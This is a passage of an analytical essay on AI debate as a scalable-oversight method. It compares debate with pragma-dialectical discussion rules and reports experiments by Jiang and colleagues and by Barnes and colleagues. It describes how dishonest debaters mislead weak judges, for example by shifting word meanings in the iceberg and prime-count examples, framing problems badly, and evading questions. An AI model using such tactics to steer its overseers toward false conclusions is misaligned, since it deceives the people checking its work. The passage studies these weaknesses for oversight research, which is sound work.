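The model deals only with what the parties commit themselves to in public. Van Eemeren and Garssen tell students to ignore whether one party is a Democrat and the other a Republican, or whether the quarrel stems from a divorce. Lumer's *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics* lists among the complaints against the theory that participants need not believe their own claims. This feature suits AI debate, because the dishonest debater defends an answer that somebody else picked, and a model that required sincerity would rule out the debate.

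In an AI debate each side plays both roles. Alice is the protagonist of her own answer and the antagonist of Bob's.

### The ten rules

Each rule forbids something that would hinder resolving the disagreement. Someone who says "War is under all circumstances wrong, you can prove me wrong" commits a fallacy, because the speaker should defend the claim rather than leave the other party to disprove it.

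The table sets the rules beside a standard AI debate, in which the experimenters assign the answers.

| Rule | In plain words | In a standard AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Neither party may stop the other from stating or doubting a standpoint. | Kept by design. Each debater gets its turns whatever the other writes, though the judge has to deal with personal attacks. |
| Burden of proof | A party that puts forward a standpoint must defend it when asked. | Kept by design for the answer itself. Dodged questions about smaller claims are left to the judge. |
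| Standpoint | An attack must address what the other party actually said. | Left to the judge, who can check the transcript. |
| Relevance | A defence must consist of arguments that bear on the standpoint. | Left to the judge. |
| Unexpressed premise | A party may not invent assumptions for the other party or disown its own. | Left to the judge. |
| Starting point | A party may not pretend that the two agreed on something, or deny that they did. | Left to the judge, who usually has no record of any agreement. |
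| Validity | Reasoning offered as logically watertight must be so. | Left to the judge, who may be unable to follow it. |
| Argument scheme | Other reasoning must use a suitable pattern, such as an analogy, and use it correctly. | Left to the judge. |
| Concluding | If a defence fails, the protagonist must give up the standpoint. If it succeeds, the antagonist must drop the doubt. | Broken. Neither debater can change its answer. |
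| Usage | Neither party may use unclear or confusingly ambiguous wording, or misread the other on purpose. | Left to the judge. |

That leaves a lot to the judge, who is there because the subject is too hard to check directly. The opponent can help. If Alice attacks a claim that Bob never made, Bob can quote what he did say, and a judge who understands nothing about payment software can still compare the two sentences. The validity rule is harder to enforce this way. If Bob says that the fourth step of Alice's proof fails and Alice says that it holds, the judge again faces a question that is too hard to check directly.

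### Debaters who cannot give in

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, print a debate in which the broken rule is easy to see. The puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to say which of five options is the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, defends 3/7 and gives the whole solution in its first turn:

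(3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, has to defend 6, the sum of the two 3s, but never finds a solution that uses it. By the fourth round, it calls its opponent's solution valid but objects to the fractions. In the fifth, it writes that 3 × 7 + 3 uses all the numbers, although that leaves out a 7.

Two people working on the puzzle together would have stopped after one round. The concluding rule requires GPT-4o to give up its standpoint at that point, but the debate protocol doesn't allow it to. The judge, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, picked the right answer anyway, so the extra rounds only wasted time. On a question the judge can't check by arithmetic, they could do serious harm, because the judge could easily mistake four rounds of excuses for a real defence.

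Designers stop debaters from switching sides because both might end up on the same wrong answer, leaving nobody to attack it. OpenAI's early versions of debate did let a debater resign or concede an objection, but a debater who resigned still lost the reward.

The experimenters also take over the confrontation stage by choosing the two answers before the debate begins. This does no harm if one of the answers is correct, but it hides borderline cases such as the man who is 180 centimetres tall.

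In an AI debate, nobody handles the opening stage, where the debaters would agree on shared starting points. In the debate over the payment code, Alice and Bob might have agreed that "safe" means complying with the shop's release rules. Without that agreement, Alice can appeal to the release rules in her first turn and dismiss them as red tape in her third, and Bob can't accuse her of breaking an agreement. An easy way to fix this would be to have both debaters approve a short list of shared definitions and sources before they argue.

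A critical discussion has no exact equivalent of the judge in an AI debate. *Rules for a critical discussion* (van Eemeren and Grootendorst, 2003) gives an outsider, a "rational critic who judges reasonably", the task of evaluating arguments, but the parties determine whether the protagonist has won. The purpose of AI debate is to get an outside verdict, so this departure is hardly a defect. It does change whom the arguments have to convince. In a debate Alice only has to convince the judge, whereas in a critical discussion she must convince Bob, who knows the code as well as she does and will see through a bad argument.

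### Trying to win and trying to be reasonable

People in ordinary arguments want to win too, but pragma-dialectics included little about this until van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser introduced the idea of strategic manoeuvring. *Effectiveness Through Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2012) explains that an arguer who manoeuvres strategically tries to get the result that suits them best while staying within the rules. They can do this through their choice of topic, their appeals to what the audience already accepts, and their wording.

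Suppose a million customers pay at the online shop every day. Alice can say that the new code double-charges one customer in a million, while Bob can say that it double-charges somebody every day. Both statements are true, and neither debater has broken a rule.

Van Eemeren and colleagues say that manoeuvring has derailed when the wish to persuade leads an arguer to break a rule. The resulting fallacy can be hard to spot because it closely resembles a legitimate move. Appealing to precedent, for example, may be proper in a civil lawsuit but out of place in a scientific discussion.

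Van Eemeren and colleagues think that arguers don't do whatever it takes to win because they know roughly what is reasonable, assume that others know it too, and want anyone who argues unreasonably to answer for it. Without those expectations, in the researchers' view, arguers would have no reason to hold back.

The logician Levi Hedge's 1838 code for honourable controversy, reproduced in ICAR's online reference page *Rules*, includes the principle that "truth, and not victory, is the professed object of controversy". An AI debater, however, is trained to win, because its only reward depends on the verdict. The designers hope that debaters trained this way will lead the judge to the truth.

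A debater still has some motive to be reasonable, but it comes from how the judge scores the debate. If Bob always points out Alice's distortions and the judge marks her down for them, distortions lose debates and training makes them rarer, even if Alice doesn't care about fairness. This motive is only as strong as the judge's ability to recognise breaches, so it does nothing about a breach that the judge can't recognise even after Bob has pointed to it. Bob may also gain by accusing Alice of a breach she didn't commit. Van Eemeren and colleagues remark that nobody is keen to look unreasonable. A trained debater would presumably learn to avoid looking unreasonable too, and might keep up the appearance long after it had stopped arguing reasonably.

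A debater in a zero-sum game gains nothing by giving up a refuted answer, because conceding means losing. Pragma-dialecticians hold that the rules of reasonable discussion bind people only under certain preconditions, one of which is that the discussants have the right attitude. By that standard, a debater trained purely to win may not be taking part in a critical discussion, even if the transcript is civil.

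### Do people notice when someone breaks a rule?

Much then depends on whether judges object to fallacies. Between 1995 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels tested whether people without training consider fallacies unreasonable. They ran about fifty small experiments on 24 types of fallacy, mostly with Dutch secondary-school pupils.

The participants read short dialogues, 48 in most of the experiments, and rated the last remark in each from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, someone says that a Ford simply drives better, and the other person replies that the first speaker knows nothing about cars. Other dialogues contained a similar remark that broke no rule. In one, a scientist boasts of impeccable integrity, and the other person replies that the scientist has already been caught tampering with results twice. This is also a personal attack, but it is allowed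 because the scientist's integrity was the subject.

These are some of the average ratings that van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2011) report in *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted*:

| Last remark in the dialogue | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens violence | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Shifts the burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it | 2.56 | 5.56 |
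| Appeals to popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Attacks the person directly | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Draws a false analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 |
| Appeals to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Replies "you do it too" | 4.45 | 5.29 |

Participants rated the remarks that broke a rule lower for every fallacy except one, the argument that a factual claim must be false because its consequences would be unwelcome. This fallacy resembles *reductio ad absurdum*, the sound method of refuting a claim by showing that it leads to an absurdity, and participants rated the two about equally (3.92 and 4.39). That is a problem for judges of technical debates, where the sound method is common.

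*The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) describes two precautions against the possibility that the pupils were objecting only to rudeness. The researchers put rude phrases into the sound replies as well, and they set the dialogues in a home, in politics or in science. Politics and science are both formal settings, so if only manners mattered, the fallacies should have scored similarly in both, but they scored lower in science. Even "you do it too", which people tended to accept in the other settings, averaged between 3.22 and 3.78 in science across six studies.

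In repeat studies in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia, the direct personal attack always scored worst, an attack on the speaker's motives came next, and "you do it too" scored best. In another experiment, 56 pupils rated dialogues themselves and guessed how friends or relatives would rate similar ones, and the pattern was the same. So people seem to expect others to share their standards, as the account of strategic manoeuvring requires.

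Zenker (2010), in *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways?*, objects that none of this can show that the rules are right. Whether they are good norms depends on how well they help people resolve disagreements, not on whether pupils share them. Van Eemeren and colleagues agree that such data can neither prove nor refute the rules, since nobody can infer what people ought to do from what they approve of. Zenker then asks why anyone should collect the data, since the theory would have stood unchanged even if the pupils had found threats of violence perfectly reasonable. His answer is that the surprises are useful as leads for further work.

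The objection that ratings can't validate the rules matters much less for AI debate, because a designer only needs the ratings to indicate whether judges will notice a breach. But the evidence comes from easy cases. Zenker points out that the experiments covered only four of the ten rules, that the dialogues were deliberately close to trivial, and that people were more lenient towards a fallacy if they agreed with the view it supported. *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* adds that personal attacks, which people firmly condemn in these experiments, go undetected more often than not in real life. A trained debater will use the fallacies that judges miss, since the obvious ones lose. Participants also never had to say who had won the argument, and a judge may well find a remark unreasonable and still vote for the debater who made it.

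### Agreement and truth

A debate could follow all ten rules and still end in the wrong answer. This is the main objection to pragma-dialectics as a whole, because the rules are for resolving disagreements, and people can resolve a disagreement by agreeing on something false.

Take two people who both believe that supersonic aircraft have never existed. They disagree about whether anyone has ever flown from London to New York in under four hours, discuss it by the rules, and conclude that nobody has. They have argued impeccably from a false starting point. (Concorde used to do it routinely.)

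Biro and Siegel (2006), in *Rationality, Reasonableness, and Critical Rationalism*, criticize van Eemeren and Grootendorst for counting rules as reasonable only to the extent that they help resolve the difference of opinion. In *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma* (2010), Siegel and Biro say that a conclusion can be reasonable by pragma-dialectical standards but "patently unreasonable, epistemically speaking", meaning that nobody has good grounds to believe it. Lumer makes the same criticism of every theory that takes consensus as the goal.

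Pragma-dialecticians reply as critical rationalists, who follow Karl Popper's view that people can test claims but never establish them for certain. *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) traces this reasoning to the Münchhausen trilemma. Anyone who tries to justify a claim completely must give reasons for their reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at an arbitrary point. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst find all three unacceptable, so they give up on complete justification and ask whether a claim has stood up to criticism so far. Their rules forbid a protagonist to conclude from a successful defence that a standpoint is true, and the discussion starts again if someone brings new evidence against it.

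Garssen and van Laar (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, accept that pragma-dialectics judges standpoints only against starting points that the disputants choose. Siegel and Biro think this concedes their objection. The dispute is still unresolved, with Garssen (2023) answering a newer criticism by Siegel and Siegel (2024) replying in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments*.

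A developer who asks whether the code charges customers twice wants to know whether it does, even if the critical rationalists are right that no procedure can certify the truth. Agreement between two AI systems is only evidence of the answer, and how strong that evidence is depends on matters the ten rules don't settle. Testing a claim by criticism works if some critic can see what is wrong with it. Two copies of one model have learned from the same data, so they probably share many false beliefs that neither would think to challenge. The shared list of starting points suggested for Alice and Bob may contain such beliefs too, so the judge should be free to question anything on it.

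### Letting the debaters change their minds

Jiang and colleagues tried a protocol called Disagreement Resolution, which is much closer to a critical discussion. Two AI models separately answer a multiple-choice question and give their reasoning. Jiang and colleagues call the models consultants, but neither has to defend an assigned answer, as the adviser in a consultancy experiment does. Both are instructed to look for the correct answer.

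If the two consultants disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning. Each then lists every point of conflict and judges which of them has the stronger argument on it, or calls it a tie. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and states its confidence as low, medium or high. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. This is close to what the ancient rhetoricians meant by "the issue". The exchange ends when the two agree, or after five turns. A weaker model then reads their final positions and gives the verdict, and it can overrule the consultants even when they agree.

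One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. All four consultants are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the comparison between protocols matters more than the scores.

The questions came from three benchmarks. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search won't give the answer. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard questions from more than a hundred subjects, and the researchers used only the multiple-choice ones that needed no pictures. From the three benchmarks, they kept only the questions on which the consultants disagreed and exactly one consultant was right, which left 620 cases.

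In the "separate cases" condition, each consultant argued for its own answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments.

| Consultants | Judge alone | Separate cases | Debate | Disagreement Resolution | Stronger consultant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
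| Overall | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of consultants, judge and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. However, debate performed poorly in this comparison. One of the two debaters was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, slightly better than the judges who read the debates. Judges also did better with the separate cases than with the debates.

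The overall score of 62.1% is also a little less than a judge would have got by always believing the stronger consultant. But an overseer may not know which consultant is stronger, so Jiang and colleagues ran a version in which each started out right about half the time, and always believing either one would score roughly 50%. Disagreement Resolution still scored above 50% in nine of the twelve combinations, and averaged about 59%, compared with 42% for debate. This is the best evidence that the discussion itself helps. The worst exception was HLE with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, where the judges got only about 35% right.

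That low score came from false agreement, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. In the main experiment, both pairs reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every benchmark, yet the judges were wrong 38% of the time. So in roughly one discussion in three, the consultant that started with the right answer gave it up. A discussant that gives way as readily as GPT-4o did is no more useful than one that never does. GPT-4o adopted its partner's answer on 86% of its turns, 50% to the right answer and 36% to the wrong one.

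The judges rarely caught the mistake. GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of 607 agreements between the consultants. The consultants were settling the dispute themselves, as parties to a critical discussion should, and the overseer was approving the result. With more capable judges and the GPT-4o and Claude pair, debate scored about three points higher, perhaps because such judges could learn from the disagreement.

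Jiang and colleagues also offer a proof that Disagreement Resolution does better than debate when the judge is weak and the consultants' confidence is reliable. They measure reliability with a score β, the average squared gap between a consultant's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if its answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A wrong answer given with at least 50% confidence adds at least a quarter to that average. If consultants are always at least that confident, their error rate is at most 4β, and both are right at least 1 − 8β of the time. This guarantees better than a coin toss only if β is below 0.0625. But the experimenters counted "high" confidence as 75%, so no consultant could score below 0.0625, and the case for the protocol therefore rests on the experiment.

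The experiment has two limitations that matter for oversight. First, Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that a thoroughly dishonest model would be about as dangerous in their protocol as in debate. Second, they did no training. If developers rewarded consultants for reaching agreement, the models might learn to give way, as GPT-4o tended to.

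All three benchmarks have fixed answers, so it was possible to check whether the consultants had agreed on a correct one. If the same two consultants discussed whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall, one would very likely adopt the other's answer within a turn or two. The disagreement would count as resolved even though neither consultant had been wrong to begin with, and there would be no answer key to show this.

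## How can ambiguous wording decide a debate, and does cross-examination prevent it?

The rules of a critical discussion forbid unclear or confusingly ambiguous wording, and in an AI debate the judge has to enforce them. In 2019 the OpenAI team that rehearsed debates with people found that judges couldn't do this reliably. Dishonest debaters got away with shifting the meaning of phrases as plain as "the iceberg", so the team introduced cross-examination to stop them.

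### The 2019 experiments

Barnes and colleagues began with free-form debates in which two people took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The first was the workers' accuracy before reading anything. The second, which was harder to beat, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer.

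The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could also question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so careless judging can't have been the whole problem. The team then dropped the statistical comparisons and set the target of more than 90% correct verdicts in ten minutes. They wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, as it does in the theory, rather than a small edge over a baseline.

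In theory, the honest debater gains that advantage by zooming in on the flaw in the other side's case. In the free-form debates, the dishonest debater could usually evade this. In one exchange about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to know what "varying" meant and added a question of its own. Judges lost track of which questions the debaters had answered. Much of the time, the two sides repeated their best points in slightly different words.

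The stricter format was meant to end this. Debaters conceded or challenged objections, and the next round covered a single challenged one. Each argument consisted of two to four claims and had to fit into 250 characters. A debater had to commit to a short, specific claim, but could still choose afterwards what the claim had meant.

### A claim with two meanings

Suppose the dishonest debater wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y. It argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but words X so that it has two reasonable readings. The first, X1, is true but doesn't imply Y, and the second, X2, implies Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges the truth of X, the dishonest one says it meant X1. If the honest debater challenges the step from X to Y, the dishonest one says it meant X2. The format makes this easier because the next round covers only one of the two challenges, and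 each half of the argument looks fine by itself. Barnes and colleagues compare the trick to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which somebody makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

The main example is an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows.

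The error is easier to see with made-up numbers. Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kilograms and has a 100-litre air pocket below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 900 litres, with 800 litres of ice and 100 litres of air under the surface. When the air escapes, water fills the pocket and the iceberg settles until 900 litres of ice are under the surface. The displacement of the ice alone has risen by 100 litres, but the total displacement of ice and air is still 900 litres, so the water level doesn't change.

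"Its displacement increases" is therefore true if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and false if it means the ice and the air. The tub would overflow only if the claim were true in the second sense. ("Displacement" might also include displaced air, and "weight" might or might not allow for the slight lift that air gives any object.) The debaters were arguing about volume, which most judges understand. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to get much worse with unfamiliar concepts.

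Their other example uses the same splitting game that worked for the primes below a trillion. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims nine. After one split, it has to defend a count of five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It now needs two smaller counts that add up to five, so it claims three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", a phrase that may or may not include 5. The first count is correct. The second is also correct if the range includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, its only prime is 7, and the total is four.

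Ruling against anyone who makes an ambiguous statement would not solve this, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit and will make ambiguous statements too. In the iceberg debate, the correct reply is "The iceberg's displacement stays the same", which has the same two readings as the claim it answers. Under such a rule, the dishonest debater could win by pointing out the ambiguity in that reply.

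The honest debater can also ask which meaning the other side intends. That works for "between 5 and 10", which has only a couple of readings, but it may fail when separating all the possible readings would take more text than the judge can read. Alternatively, the honest debater can point out that the other side first used the total displacement and is now defending only the displacement of the ice. The judge then has to remember both rounds and compare how the phrase was used in each. Barnes and colleagues thought pointing out the switch might sometimes work, but found it unreliable.

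They also describe a more abstract case, which shows why asking questions isn't enough in a long argument. A computation has 2^n steps, and its memory at any moment is too large to fit in the transcript. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and gives a short description of the memory at the halfway point. At first, the honest debater can find which half contains the error. Only one exact midpoint follows from the start and only one leads to the claimed end, and the two differ in at least one bit, so asking about that bit is enough. But a couple of moves later, the debaters are discussing a stretch from the middle of the computation, with only short descriptions of its beginning, midpoint and end. Exponentially many exact midpoints may then fit the first half and exponentially many may fit the second, even if none fits both, so no manageable number of questions will show which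 half contains the error.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Another weakness of asking the opponent directly is that by then they know where the attack is heading. A person can't forget this, but with an AI system, the organisers can save a copy from earlier in the debate and question that instead. Barnes told Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP that this option was one of the things that made the team's method feel much more promising.

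In the iceberg debate, it works like this:

1. The dishonest debater writes its argument, and the organisers save a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The honest debater asks the copy, in at most 200 characters, whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice.
3. The copy replies, also in at most 200 characters. It doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater is going to challenge.
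4. The honest debater may put the question to fresh copies a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which reply to show the judge.
5. The honest debater decides which part of the argument to challenge.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it takes up hardly any of the judge's time.

If the copies usually reply that they mean only the ice, the honest debater challenges the conclusion, because more ice under water doesn't imply that more water has to go somewhere. If they usually reply that they mean the ice and the air, the honest debater challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks and its displacement increases, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. If the copies give different replies, the honest debater can show the judge both. If a copy refuses to answer or objects to both options, the honest debater rephrases the question to meet the objection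 and, if that fails, quotes the refusal as a sign of evasion.

In the prime debate, the copy replies that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10, which makes the count of two false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two ranges overlap, so their counts can't simply be added.

Cross-examination helps with the enormous computation for the same reason. The honest debater can ask a copy from the start of the game about any bit at any step. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a complete written record of the computation, and the honest debater can find the error by splitting that record. If the dishonest debater later gives an answer that departs from the record, a copy will probably contradict the new answer.

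Since each debater can make the other commit to a position early, they can also build a set of shared claims. This supplies part of the opening stage that an AI debate otherwise lacks.

Barnes and colleagues could only imitate this with people. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the earlier round, have the opponent settle on a meaning and replay the debate from there. This version requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. In another version, which they had not tested, each side has a partner waiting outside the room. The partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. If the challenger's own partner can tell the two answers apart, the challenger wins.

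They report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", basing this on examples rather than a comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it. They also expected that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

Training could also cause problems. A dishonest debater benefits if its opponent can't predict its answers, but its own copies need to predict them to keep their story consistent, and the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players. Partners lose unless they make the same move, but the other pair can work out any move they could agree on. Barnes and colleagues think such a game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the players use, at least one player would gain by switching. A model in training might therefore never settle on a strategy.

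### The gain on paper

In the formal version of debate, two debaters who play optimally can guide a fast judge to the right answer on every question in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues say that adding cross-examination lets them do so for every question in NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE. NEXP is the set of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may itself be exponentially long. With cross-examination, the judge still reads only a short transcript but can rely on the debaters having committed themselves to all the details that don't appear in it.

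This result needs debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, where a "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check using random numbers. MA is close to NP, which the judge could already handle with a single AI system and no debate.

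Barnes ran into this limit while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. Barnes believed that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, seemed to imply that one jet would reach farther. The honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Cross-examination makes debaters say what they mean, but here nobody was hiding a meaning. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that a dishonest debater could probably build an argument with a hidden flaw of this kind for every physics question they had studied.

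(A later formal model by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is also called "debate with cross-examination", but it works differently. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it, one AI system states the probability of each next bit in a computation. The other either accepts the number or stops the debate to dispute it, and the judge then rules on that number alone. Nobody questions an earlier copy, and a stated probability has no second meaning to retreat to.)

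### Clear meanings and borderline cases

The usage rule of pragma-dialectics requires speakers to be clear and listeners not to misread them on purpose, and anyone who finds a phrase unclear can ask for a more precise one. That may be enough when both people want to resolve their disagreement, since both benefit from being understood. But a dishonest debater benefits from staying vague for as long as possible. In cross-examination, the opponent asks for the same precision before the debater can tell which meaning would suit it best. This does little to stop a debater from misreading its opponent on purpose and hoping that the judge doesn't check.

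Making a claim precise settles a dispute only if the precise claim is true or false. In the payment code debate, Alice and Bob disagreed about whether money refunded the next day was a "loss of customer funds". Suppose each questions ten earlier copies of the other, and every copy sticks to its own side's meaning. Neither side has been evasive or inconsistent. The judge now knows exactly what they disagree about, which is useful, but still can't say who is right unless the shop has defined the phrase.

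Whether the man of 180 centimetres is tall is no easier to settle. When asked what "tall" means, one debater's copies might all say "over 178 centimetres" and the other's might all say "over 183". Both answers are clear, but each debater wins under its own definition.

Cross-examination could even do harm here. People give inconsistent answers about borderline cases, and a model may well do the same. Suppose the honest debater's copies are asked ten times whether the man is tall, and they answer yes seven times and no three times. The rules let the opponent pick one of each and present them as a contradiction. Inconsistent answers are good evidence of cheating in the iceberg debate, but with a word like "tall" they may arise just because the word has no sharp boundary.

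The most accurate reply about a borderline case can look like an evasion. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debater who says of a claim that "it's not really correct to say it's true or false". They suggest that a debater who gives such a non-committal answer should not be able to rely on the claim afterwards, which seems fair. But if the judge also takes the answer as a sign of dishonesty, a debater who has described a borderline case correctly will lose. Judges would need to know beforehand that "neither" is sometimes the right answer, and an opponent who disagrees should have to produce a definition or a fact that shows the claim is true or false.

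Barnes and Christiano recognised that truth can be a poor test for some sentences, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. Their later rules have debaters argue over which answer to a question is better. This avoids forcing a choice between true and false, but the judge still needs a standard for "better".

### Control of the framework

Debaters can mislead without using ambiguous wording. The OpenAI team saw dishonest debaters do this by breaking problems down in the wrong way. The team also worried that speaking first or last could give a debater an advantage. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed to policy debate, a form of competitive debating where building a case and attacking one are well known to differ in difficulty. The team made the format symmetrical by having both debaters write at the same time, each making a positive argument and attacking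 the other's.

Symmetry lets the honest debater offer a better framework, but it doesn't remove the bad one. The rule that each round covers a single objection can even protect the bad framework. For example, Alice's list about the payment code has two subquestions, and the answer to both is yes, so Bob loses whichever he challenges. His real objection is that the list leaves out the customers who pay twice, but he can't attach it to any single claim.

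Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding to every argument the question of which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. Bob can now choose this question for the next round. He can accept everything on Alice's list and argue that the list doesn't show the code is safe.

This seems a good repair, but it has a drawback. Narrowing a debate is meant to spare the judge from weighing two whole cases. In Bob's new round, the judge has to decide whether a list is complete enough, which can be another large question. If it is, Bob has to break it down further before the judge can answer it with confidence.

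The instructions to judges are also better suited to catching ambiguity than to catching a bad framework. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A judge should therefore look for evidence of dishonesty rather than weigh the overall strength of the two cases. The judge may also take any claim that both debaters accept as true. This makes it easy to catch a debater whose copies contradict each other. But Alice's list contains no lie, and Bob accepts every item on it. If he doesn't think to use the extra question, a judge who follows the instructions will have no reason to doubt her.

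### Does rewording a question change the verdict?

If wording matters as much as these examples suggest, rephrasing or negating the question might change a debate's outcome. The closest measurements of this effect come from AI models answering questions or grading answers, and from debating competitions.

*FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robot simulations. It kept the facts the same and introduced a slant through the question, through a premise placed before a neutral question, or through both. Models that scored well on each version separately could still change their answers from one version to another. However, these models had no opponent to point out a slanted premise. A second debater might correct for the slant or exploit it.

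*JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 AI judges the same requests in different words, using 880 items in all. Because a judge can disagree with itself even on identical wording, the researchers compared its agreement across wordings with its agreement when the same wording was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, by 0.181 on the task that used ordered ratings and by 0.057 on the next worst. The larger figure may overstate the risk in debate, where the judge picks one of two sides instead of giving a rating. Another limitation is that the experiment reworded the judge's instructions, not the question debaters would argue about.

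Debating competitions have human judges and publish results for each motion, the statement that one side supports and the other opposes. WSDC 2025's *Motion Statistics* report these results for the World Schools Debating Championships. In the first eight rounds, with 28 or 29 debates on each motion, the most lopsided result was 9 wins for the proposition and 20 for the opposition, on whether the Holy See should recognise China's underground Catholic church. The result that most favoured the proposition was 19 to 10, on a motion about celebrity feuds. Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* explain that the site labels such results by testing how strongly they count against the assumption that the motion is fair. The Holy See motion counts as unbalanced at the 5% level. But even if all eight motions were perfectly fair, at least one would look that lopsided more than a third of the time.

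Results from the 2023 world championship for universities are firmer evidence that some motions favour one side. Each debate has two government teams and two opposition teams, which score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so teams on each side would average 1.5 points on an even motion. In WUDC 2023's *Motion Statistics*, government teams averaged only 1.08 on a motion that friendlier ties with China are in Taiwan's interests. Over 64 debates, that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

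It still doesn't show that the wording was responsible. The government side may have had the weaker case, and nobody ran the same motion in reverse. The celebrity motion was phrased as "This House Opposes", so the proposition's 19 wins were wins for the critics of celebrity feuds. If the organisers had written "supports", the critics would have been on the other side, and we can't tell from the published figures whether they would still have won.

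Negating a question can also change which side benefits from arguing for or against the motion. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that the side arguing against the motion won between 55% and 63% of debates of three to five rounds on debate.org, and suggests that this was because it often spoke last. *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate* (Henson, 2014) found that human judges at the Tournament of Champions, an American school competition, favoured one side even after adjusting for the quality of the teams. If negating a question turns the opposing side into the supporting side, verdicts could change even when judges understand both versions perfectly.

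There seems to be no published experiment that rewords or negates the question in an AI debate with human judges. Researchers could run one on the physics puzzles without much difficulty. Half the judges would read a debate on "Does the water level stay the same when the ice melts?" and half a debate on "Does the water level change when the ice melts?", with the speaking order balanced across both groups. A second set of judges for each wording would show how much verdicts vary when the wording stays the same. Because the puzzle has a known answer, the researchers could also see which wording led more judges to the wrong one. If they instead compared "Is a man of 180 centimetres tall?" with "Is a man of 180 centimetres not tall?", they would have no known answer to check against, so they could measure how much the verdicts changed but couldn't tell which group was wrong.

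## Who has to prove what, and how sure must the judge be?

Negating a question can also reverse a verdict even when the judge believes the same things after each debate. Suppose the online shop defines a "safe" code change as one that never charges a customer twice, so the question has an answer. After hearing Alice and Bob, the judge is 60% sure that the change is safe. The shop tells its judges to accept a claim only if they are at least 75% sure of it.

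If the shop asked "Is it safe?", the claim fails because the judge is only 60% sure of it, and the new code stays out. If the shop asked "Is it unsafe?", that claim fails too, because the judge is only 40% sure of it, and the new code goes live. The same evidence leads to opposite decisions whenever the judge is between 25% and 75% sure that the code is safe.

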